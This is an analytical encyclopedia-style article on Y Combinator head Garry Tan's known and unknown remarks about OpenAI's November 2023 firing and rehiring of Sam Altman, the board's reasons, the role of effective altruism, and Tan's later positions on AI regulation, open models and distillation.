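# Garry Tan's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

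## The firing of Sam Altman and Garry Tan's ties to OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late on 21 November, after nearly all of its employees had threatened to leave, the company announced an agreement to bring him back. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator (YC), the San Francisco startup accelerator that Altman led before he joined OpenAI full time. Observers describe Tan as a supporter of Altman and a critic of effective altruism, a movement to which two of the directors who fired Altman had ties. Understanding Tan's comments on the crisis requires some knowledge of those directors and their unusual power over a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion.

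### How a charity came to control the company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Within a few years the founders decided they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and give equity to employees. Unusually, first-round backers could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above that cap belonged to the nonprofit.

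The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

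OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, who elect the board. Microsoft had reportedly put in $13 billion without a board seat, according to Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit*, which also lists YC among the investors with no say in the company's direction. The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

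Six people sat on the board in November 2023, and three worked at OpenAI. Altman had founded the location-sharing startup Loopt before he ran YC. Brockman, the chairman and OpenAI's president, had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition system that did much to start the deep learning boom. The other three came from outside the company and held no equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who led strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

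Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left the board earlier in 2023, and the remaining directors had not replaced them. With six directors instead of nine, a majority required four votes rather than five.

### AI safety, effective altruism and effective accelerationism

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. In 2019, OpenAI counted safety as one of its three main areas of work. Altman had also spoken publicly about the existential dangers of future AI, so concern for safety alone did not set him apart from his board.

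Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from advanced AI. EA's reputation was at a low point in November 2023 because a jury had just convicted its most famous adherent, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began online in 2022, and its name is a play on that of an older movement, effective altruism. Its followers want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose efforts to slow it down.

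Two of the six directors had documented ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with roots in the movement. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. No comparable ties are on record for the other four. The board's connection to the movement predated 2023, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was a director when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. Toner and McCauley cast two of the four votes against Altman. The other two came from the head of Quora and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both were needed for a majority.

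### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call at the board's request. According to Brockman's later account on X, reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), every director except Brockman was on the call, and Sutskever told Altman he was fired. Sutskever then called Brockman to tell him he had lost his own board seat.

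OpenAI (2023) announced the firing at once, saying that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had about a minute's notice. The directors gave no examples of Altman's lack of candor, but Toner said in 2024 that all four had come to feel they could not believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024).

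The board had expected Brockman to stay on as president, but within hours he posted a message to staff that ended "i quit". Three senior researchers also resigned. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* that by Saturday afternoon prominent people in Silicon Valley were calling the firing the biggest scandal in technology since Apple dismissed Steve Jobs. Investors had begun to press for Altman's return.

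On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was now working to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft had hired Altman, Brockman and the three researchers to run a new AI research group.

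On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Money as well as loyalty may have motivated employees, since a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was in doubt while Altman was out. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

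The deal came late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned with him, but neither regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed from the old board.

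The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI after the crisis, at least formally. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement since October 2025, in which the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of a public benefit corporation and appoints all of its directors. Investors' returns are no longer capped. Altman is back on the Foundation's board, whose other members include Taylor, D'Angelo and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

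### Tan, Altman and Y Combinator

Y Combinator gives very young companies a little money and a few months of coaching in exchange for equity. Its alumni and partners form one of the densest networks in the technology industry, and both Tan and Altman built much of their careers in it.

Altman was in the first group of founders YC funded, in 2005. Tan worked at Microsoft and the data company Palantir, co-founded the blogging service Posterous in 2008, and joined YC as designer in residence and partner in 2011. In 2014 Paul Graham, who had founded YC with his wife Jessica Livingston and two others, made Altman its president, describing him as "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". Tan worked under Altman for less than two years before leaving in November 2015 to work on his own venture fund, Initialized Capital. OpenAI was founded the next month, while Altman was still YC's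 president.

Tan returned to YC in January 2023 to take over from Geoff Ralston, more than three years after Altman had left. He had been in the job for ten months when OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he commented on the crisis as the head of an organisation with its own interests in the outcome.

One of these was YC's stake in OpenAI. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, estimated it at about 0.6 percent, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's then valuation of $852 billion. His source was one unnamed person who knew several OpenAI investors, and YC's share in November 2023 may have been different. Even a much smaller stake would have given YC a reason to want the company to stay intact.

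Thousands of companies built products on OpenAI's services in 2023 and would have suffered if most of its staff had left. Many of them must have been YC companies, given how many software startups YC funds, though there seems to be no published count.

Shear, whom the board chose to replace Altman, had been in the first YC group with him eighteen years earlier, with a startup that preceded Twitch. When Altman returned, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

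### The dispute over how Altman left Y Combinator

After OpenAI fired Altman in November 2023, the Washington Post reported that Graham had asked him to leave YC in 2019. Al-Sibai retold this more bluntly in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, writing that Graham had sacked him. If either version is right, OpenAI's directors were not the first to lose patience with Altman, which makes their decision easier to defend.

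Graham denied in 2024 that YC had fired Altman, in a statement that Gruber reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He* (2026). He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that if he meant to work on OpenAI full time, YC should find somebody else to run it, and he agreed. Graham wrote, "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," and said they would have been just as content if Altman had given up OpenAI.

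Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a different account in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. By 2018, they wrote, several YC partners were frustrated enough with Altman's behaviour to complain to Graham. Graham and Livingston spoke frankly with Altman, and Graham afterwards told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. YC wrote in a May 2019 blog post that Altman was becoming chairman. Someone later edited the post to say that he had left any formal position, and then removed that phrase too. A 2021 securities filing still listed him as chairman, which Altman says he learned only much later. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Graham once told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time".

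Graham replied within days that he had not removed Altman. He said the remark about lying concerned only Altman's assurance to the founders that YC's partners were happy. A partner later told Graham that they had not been, so Graham concluded that Altman was either out of touch or lying. Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. Altman maintains that YC never fired him and that he did not resist leaving.

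Much of this dispute is about wording. Graham told *The New Yorker* that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", and in both accounts Altman leaves after the founders raise the matter. The more substantive disagreement is about the order of events. Farrow and Marantz have the partners complaining before Altman left, which would make their distrust a cause of his departure. Graham remembers hearing of their unhappiness from a partner after Altman had resigned, which would rule that out. Graham was there, unlike Farrow and Marantz, but he was writing from memory some seven years later, while they drew on several YC founders and partners and on documents from the time. Gruber also noticed that none of Graham's replies describes Altman as honest.

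Tan can hardly settle the point. He was at Initialized Capital in 2018 and 2019, so anything he knows about those conversations is probably secondhand.

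## What Tan said about the firing, and what is known of the board's reasons

### Tan's own words

No public statement by Tan about the firing is known from the five days of the crisis, whether on X, in an interview or on a podcast. This is surprising because he posts on X often and has a connection to Altman. He may have written something that he later deleted or that nobody quoted, and he may have spoken privately to people at OpenAI.

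Journalists who collected reactions did not quote Tan. Business Insider's *The tech world reacts in shock to Sam Altman's departure from OpenAI* (2023) quotes Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, the journalist Kara Swisher and several AI enthusiasts. A similar list in VentureBeat includes Nadella, Schmidt, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Both outlets published on the first evening, so Tan's absence means little.

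An online bibliography of writing about Altman lists a post by Tan on X dated 2 December 2023, a few days after Toner formally resigned from the board. The post probably concerned Altman or OpenAI, since the compiler filed it with material on Altman. The entry includes none of the text, so it is unclear whether Tan praised Altman, criticised the way the board acted, blamed effective altruism or did none of these. Nothing else by Tan on the subject has surfaced from 2023.

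His view of the firing at the time is therefore unknown. His later opinions are a poor guide to it, since the crisis may have changed them.

### What Conway, Khosla and Andreessen said

Others in Tan's circle did comment on the record, and some simply praised Altman. Eric Schmidt called him "a hero of mine", and Paul Graham wrote on 19 November that nobody in the world was better at handling this kind of situation.

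Late on the Friday, Ron Conway, a veteran investor in young startups, called the firing a "Board coup" in a post, according to Lichtenberg and Ivanova. He also called it irresponsible and unfair to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's staff. He did not say in the post why he thought the directors had done it.

Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the firing on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. In an opinion piece for The Information, he wrote that this could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title as the kind of credential that gives people a false sense of understanding how startups work. More broadly, he argued that founders make the best leaders, and that the benefits of good ones far outweigh the risks of bad ones. Khosla had a large financial interest in the outcome,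 and he based his argument on who the directors were, saying little about what Altman had or had not told them.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, saw a fight between people who want to speed AI up and "doomers" who fear it. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quotes his post from the Saturday, "E/acc!" The article also reports that he reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that they had wasted their shot on a "ridiculous stunt". An account called Beff Jezos, which promotes effective accelerationism, replied that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and advised founders to choose directors friendly to e/acc.

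David Sacks, another venture capitalist, proposed that OpenAI reinstate Altman, fill the board with founders and investors who had "skin in the game", and abolish the arrangement that had made the firing possible by converting the nonprofit into an ordinary corporation.

The critics' complaints differed, and Tan did not necessarily agree with all of them. Someone could share Conway's anger at the board's methods and still think, unlike Sacks, that a nonprofit should control OpenAI, or could dislike effective altruism without believing that it explained the firing. The board had not yet given a full account of its reasons when these critics spoke.

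### Safety and speed as motives

Many early press reports pointed to a dispute over safety. A person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had clashed over the pace of development and how to sell products and reduce possible harms, as Lichtenberg and Ivanova recounted at the time. Current and former employees told the *New York Times* that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive in starting new products. These reports made the accelerationists' story plausible, but they relied on unnamed sources at a time when everyone involved was trying to shape the news. The board could also have disagreed with Altman about safety without firing him for that reason.

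Shear, the new interim chief executive, was the first to deny the theory publicly. Shear (2023) wrote on X that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. As a newcomer, he had little reason to protect the directors, although he did need to calm employees who were about to leave. The word "specific" also leaves some room for more general unease about safety. He was also repeating what the directors had told him, without the evidence he soon demanded from them.

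Toner made a similar denial when she left, writing that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Toner, 2023). Unlike Shear, she knew the reasons at first hand. But she also had an obvious interest in how people remembered them, and her thread gave no examples.

The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed the former directors, among others. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, on the day it gave Altman back his board seat. The lawyers concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their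 broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The company was also paying for the review and had already reinstated Altman. The finding about motive still deserves considerable weight because it matches what Toner says, and the directors who fired Altman disagree with the board that replaced them about nearly everything else. Both sides had reasons to play down safety as a motive. Toner did not want to look like an ideologue, and OpenAI did not want customers to think its products were dangerous. But if the directors had been trying to stop a particular model or slow the company down, the documents should contain some sign of it, and the new board would have had good reason to say so.

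### The complaints about Altman's honesty

Toner gave her fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. Her best-known example, reported in Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, was that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. She said that after she published a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

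The failure to mention ChatGPT's release may have been careless rather than deceptive, because OpenAI released it as a "research preview" and did not expect it to become a sensation. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it, and it removed him as owner in 2024. The charge about safety processes is more serious, because a board responsible for safety cannot do its job with false information.

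Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to WilmerHale's finding that safety and the pace of development had not driven the decision. This hardly addressed her complaint, since she was accusing Altman of dishonesty and had denied wanting to slow the company down.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about Altman and OpenAI, provided more detail in 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her account, describes how the board came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. In one episode from the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. When Toner asked for the paperwork, it turned out that the joint board had approved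 only one. Hagey relied heavily on insiders, some of whom had taken sides, but documents could confirm or refute a claim this specific.

Her account also shows that much of the case against Altman came from his own executives. Murati and Sutskever both took complaints to the outside directors. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported in December 2023 that Sutskever, weeks before the vote, recommended firing Altman and cited about twenty occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives.

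Sutskever confirmed the outline in October 2025, in sworn pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned.

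The deposition is strong evidence of what information the directors had when they voted, but much weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Sutskever was often repeating what others had told him. Sutskever voted for the firing but also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and testimony there may confirm or correct parts of this account.

### What effective altruism can explain

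At the time, people disagreed about how many effective altruists sat on the board. An OpenAI spokesman said none of the directors was one. The news site Semafor counted three with deep ties to the movement, a figure that others disputed. Neither claim fits the documented ties of two directors, Toner and McCauley, whom Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* also names. The number is hard to settle partly because effective altruism has no membership list, and someone can work for one of its organisations without adopting the label.

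The evidence about who started the process counts against Khosla's explanation. Sutskever wrote the memo, and Murati supplied much of its content. Neither has a known connection to effective altruism.

Effective altruism was nevertheless a concern inside OpenAI that autumn. In October, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared the company unfavourably with its rival Anthropic and criticised the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI. She told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of the paper better. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and two days before the firing they discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever.

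Some observers think this discussion prompted the vote, because it looked like the start of a campaign to remove Toner. The timing is consistent with that, and so is the vote count. If the board had replaced her with an ally of Altman, his three remaining critics would have held three of six votes, one short of a majority. But no director is known to have given this as the reason, and Sutskever had already been making his case for weeks. The discussion may explain why the board acted that week rather than why it wanted Altman gone.

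The critics' better evidence comes from after the firing. When executives warned that the company was in danger, Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent with its mission". The *New York Times* reported the remark, and the technology analyst Solis (2023) repeated it with some astonishment. Sutskever recalled the exchange in much the same way in his deposition. He also testified that the board discussed a merger that weekend with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with an emphasis on safety, and that his fellow directors were much more open to it than he was.

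Few ordinary company directors would have said or considered such things. Toner later explained that she was answering a lawyer who had claimed that the directors would breach their legal duties if they stayed and the company fell apart. She was right that they would not, given the terms investors had accepted. Still, a director who knows that the rules permit the loss of the company may find it hard to accept that risk calmly. It may be easier for people who have spent years thinking about catastrophic AI. Their outlook may also have made them take a false statement about a safety review more seriously than other directors would have.

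Effective altruism probably had some influence on how two of the directors judged Altman's conduct, and perhaps more on how long they resisted bringing him back after the firing. But the claim that it drove the firing goes well beyond the evidence. Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no documented tie to the movement, reached the same decision because of complaints about Altman's honesty.

### The case against the board, and its defence

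The critics' best argument is that the board handled Altman's removal badly. Even someone who accepts every complaint about Altman can agree with this, and it does not depend on effective altruism. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning. They publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor, then refused to give an example. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company, but they nearly lost its whole staff.

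In the board's defence, it was using a power OpenAI had deliberately given it. A board can only put a mission ahead of commercial interests if it can trust what the chief executive tells it. Sutskever told staff on the day of the firing that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Toner has defended the secrecy, saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of the plan. Altman's return within five days makes that fear look reasonable.

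She has also questioned what the employees' letter proves. She says staff heard that they had two options, Altman's return with a new board or the destruction of OpenAI, and that many feared retaliation if they opposed him. Some surely signed out of such fears or to protect the value of their shares. But the directors had also told them very little about why they fired Altman. The reporter Kali Hays wrote on 20 November that employees had heard just two examples of his conduct. He had assigned the same project to two people, and he had given two directors different opinions of a colleague. Neither sounds like grounds for firing the most successful chief executive in the industry.

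The need for surprise can justify the board's silence only until noon on Friday. After that, Altman knew he had been fired, and the directors needed the support of employees, investors and their own interim chief executive. They had a 52-page memo and could have described some of its contents without naming the people who had complained. Because they did not, Khosla, Andreessen and others were free to attribute a motive to them.

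## Tan's later statements and actions on who should govern AI companies

### Tan's views before the firing

At least some people in San Francisco already linked Tan to accelerationism when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Six weeks earlier, on 5 October 2023, the podcast Sad Francisco (2023), which is hostile to Tan, described him as the "self-appointed voice of techbros and 'effective accelerationism'".

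He also put "e/acc" on his social media profile, though the date is uncertain. According to the Wikipedia article *Effective accelerationism*, he and Marc Andreessen endorsed the movement this way. The same passage cites a July 2023 Business Insider article about technology leaders' Twitter profiles, but that article's headline names only Andreessen. Studio Dirt reported the tag on both men's profiles in December 2023, just after Forbes revealed who ran the Beff Jezos account. Tan probably adopted it in the summer or autumn of 2023. If he added it only in late November, the crisis might have prompted him, but the podcast makes that less likely.

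It is hard to infer much about Tan's views on governance from the e/acc tag. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names AI safety and effective altruism among e/acc's chief adversaries, but adds that the movement's founders support work on aligning AI with human welfare. One of them, who posts as Bayeslord, wrote that they wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Someone could also use the label out of general enthusiasm for technology, without a settled view on who should sit on an AI company's board.

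Tan discussed competition in the technology industry in a long August 2023 interview with the journalist Emily Chang for The Circuit's *Inside Silicon Valley's Famous Startup School* (2023). He used the term "little tech" for startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies. He had seen the need for the distinction that March, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and politicians had to learn that its customers included tiny companies that might miss payroll. He said people should worry about "power that is accumulated in the hands of the few", and that competition from startups was the remedy. When Chang asked whether startups had room to compete in AI with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, he was optimistic.

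Neither of them brought up AI risk or effective altruism. The interview shows that Tan was worried about concentrated power three months before the firing, though a single interview cannot establish everything he thought at the time.

### Talks about a seat on OpenAI's board

Natasha Mascarenhas reported in The Information's *Y Combinator CEO Garry Tan Discussed OpenAI Board Role* that Tan had preliminary talks with OpenAI's directors early in 2024 about joining the board. Her account was secondhand, from one person who had spoken to board members. It is unclear whether Tan or the directors raised the idea, and Tan does not appear to have responded publicly.

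The board still had only three members and needed more. The Information wrote on 17 January that nearly two months of searching had produced little. Mascarenhas's article probably appeared before 8 March, when OpenAI announced three new directors, since she did not know whether the board was still considering Tan. The new directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board with them. Instacart had gone through YC, though Simo was not one of its founders.

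A board seat for Tan would have reassured investors and given representation to the startups that buy OpenAI's services. Those startups care about prices and reliable access, and the crisis had unsettled them enough that rivals tried to win them as customers.

Tan's legal duty, however, would have been to the nonprofit's mission, not to either group. Because of YC's stake, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules might have required him to abstain from a decision to delay a profitable product on safety grounds. He would also have been supervising his former boss.

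If Mascarenhas's source was right, Tan was at least willing to consider serving on a nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive. But he may have wanted the seat in order to change that arrangement, as David Sacks had proposed in November.

### Regulation and open models in 2024

Tan spoke further about AI policy to a business audience in Washington on 22 May 2024, six months after Altman's firing. In the transcript, The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024), he mentions Altman only as someone who once had his job, and jokes that he has no plans to start an AI lab. He does not mention the firing.

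When an audience member asked about responsible AI, Tan replied that "regulation is likely necessary". He broadly supported the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. He also recommended following the example of Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. This was a surprising choice for a committed accelerationist, because Hogarth had published a widely read essay in 2023 calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI".

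Tan accepted that AI probably posed risks of bioterrorism and cyberattacks, but he was more afraid that lawmakers would respond to a "sci-fi concern" with rules that left a few models in control of the market. He said he had nightmares about this. He would rather see 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than ten worth a trillion.

Tan came closest to the question behind the OpenAI crisis when he observed that many leading AI labs were public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A friend from his YC group had chosen this form for the AI company Vicarious, on the grounds that nobody would want "the relentless profit motive" in a company that achieved artificial general intelligence. Tan called the practice "probably a positive thing".

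Shareholders normally still elect the board of a public benefit corporation, so Tan was not endorsing the structure that had allowed OpenAI's directors to fire Altman. But he shared the concern behind that structure, that pursuing profit could be dangerous in a company building very powerful AI.

Two weeks later, Tan (2024) sounded less accommodating in *Why YC went to DC*. He urged officials to favour open-source models, which outsiders can inspect and modify. He acknowledged fears that bad actors would misuse them, but wrote that these fears had "so far proven to be overblown". He thought it would be "far more dangerous" for lawmakers to give in to lobbying by the largest companies and close off AI development.

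Tan gave no evidence that the fears were overblown. The lack of a disaster by mid-2024 was some reassurance about the models available then, but much less about stronger ones. A developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, or stop users from removing its safeguards, so waiting for clear evidence of harm could mean acting too late. Tan did say "so far", which leaves him room to change his mind.

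In the same post, Tan asked the government to do more in other areas. He wanted it to require the largest firms to make their products work with competitors' products, to stop those firms from favouring their own services, and to ban agreements that prevent employees from joining rivals. He seems to have judged each rule largely by whether it would help startups compete. Again he mentioned neither the firing nor effective altruism.

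### The fight over SB 1047

At the Economic Club, Tan had also criticised bills "out of California", including some from San Francisco. He almost certainly meant SB 1047, which San Francisco's state senator, Scott Wiener, had introduced that February. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

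In June more than a hundred startups signed a letter, organised by YC, against the bill. The signatories argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than those who develop it, and warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The letter was YC's rather than a personal statement by Tan, but he was running YC and had already complained about such bills.

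In early July, Wiener replied to YC and to Andreessen's venture firm, which was also campaigning against the bill. He said the warning about jail was false, because a developer would have risked prosecution only for knowingly lying to the state. He also pointed out that the cost threshold excluded almost all startups.

Although Wiener was right about jail, he removed the criminal penalty in August. His point about the threshold is less conclusive. Few startups train models on that scale, but many build on open models from larger companies, and they would have suffered if legal risk had made those companies stop releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size without considering the risks of their uses.

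### Distillation and Anthropic's trust

By 2026 Tan was willing to go further in favour of open models. In early September three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Tan discussed the accusation on 10 September at Demo Day, where YC's startups present to investors. When asked what he would do about it, he answered, "I would do nothing," and suggested one could argue for "an American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

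According to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026), Tan argued that companies build their most advanced models on public human knowledge, so society should treat the models as a kind of public good. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic want to protect their lead, they should use pricing rather than regulation.

Tan had defended developers who chose to release their models in 2024, but now he was defending companies that copied abilities from models whose developers had kept them closed. A distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, so even a responsible board has less control over dangerous abilities if competitors can copy them freely.

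Anthropic's governance resembles OpenAI's in 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission. The trustees own no equity in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

No comment by Tan on the Trust is known, though his opinion of it would be good evidence of what he learned from OpenAI's crisis. His only relevant remark in May 2024 was a proud aside that YC alumni had started Anthropic. He is also not known to have blamed effective altruists for how an AI company is run. He posts so much on X that he may well have written about both. For now, his reputation as a critic of effective altruism comes more from the e/acc tag than from anything he is known to have said about effective altruism.

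### Did the crisis change his mind?

Tan sounded more worried in 2024 than in 2023. In August 2023 he thought startups could find room beside the giants, but nine months later he was having nightmares about a few dominant models. The OpenAI crisis took place between these interviews, but so did Biden's executive order and the introduction of SB 1047. He talked about regulation in Washington but not about the crisis.

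Tan did not use the firing as an example at the Economic Club or in his June post. This counts against the idea that the firing formed his view, because it was an obvious example for anyone who had concluded from it that safety advocates should not control AI companies. He may have used it elsewhere, since he had other opportunities, including an interview with Altman for YC in November 2024.

The crisis could still have confirmed what Tan already believed. For a few days, thousands of startups had reason to fear that their main AI supplier would collapse, which is a good argument for having many suppliers. Tan's fear of a market with only a few models is consistent with that experience, but he is not known to have linked the two.

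YC's business explains more about Tan's position. He wrote in June 2024 that YC would fund over 500 companies that year, almost all related to AI, and 149 of the 196 startups at the September 2026 Demo Day worked on AI or machine learning. Such companies benefit from cheap models and a choice of suppliers. Business Insider similarly noted that many e/acc supporters would profit from faster progress. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses.

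But YC also owns part of OpenAI, and that stake would probably be worth more if competitors could not copy OpenAI's models. Tan sided with the competitors on distillation. He may have judged that YC's startups mattered more than its OpenAI shares, or he may believe in open competition. He owes his career to startups, so his convictions are hard to separate from YC's interests.

Most likely, Tan already distrusted concentrated power before the crisis, YC's business gave him reason to keep distrusting it, and proposals to regulate AI made him more outspoken. The firing may also have influenced him, but little in his statements suggests it.

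### The safety advocates' answer

Safety advocates reject the idea that their warnings serve the largest companies. The blogger Scott Alexander responded to a version of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or higher.

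This is a good answer to people who think the warnings are insincere, but only a partial answer to Tan, because a sincere proposal can still favour large companies if only they can afford to comply. Wiener tried to address this by exempting cheaper models. Tan has not explained how competition would prevent a catastrophe. Customers can leave a company whose product is bad for them, but that does little to protect other people the product might harm.

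Neowin reported in 2024 that Toner had defended boards like the one she served on as a way to put the public good before profit. Tan's praise for public benefit corporations suggests that he partly agrees. If they disagree, it is about whether people without a financial stake should be able to overrule those who have one.

Some safety advocates think the existing checks are too weak. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic complains that Anthropic's board and Trust are opaque and open to investors' influence, and that at least one director appointed by the Trust has shown no concern about existential risk. OpenAI's experience lends some support to this criticism, since its directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out for a week.
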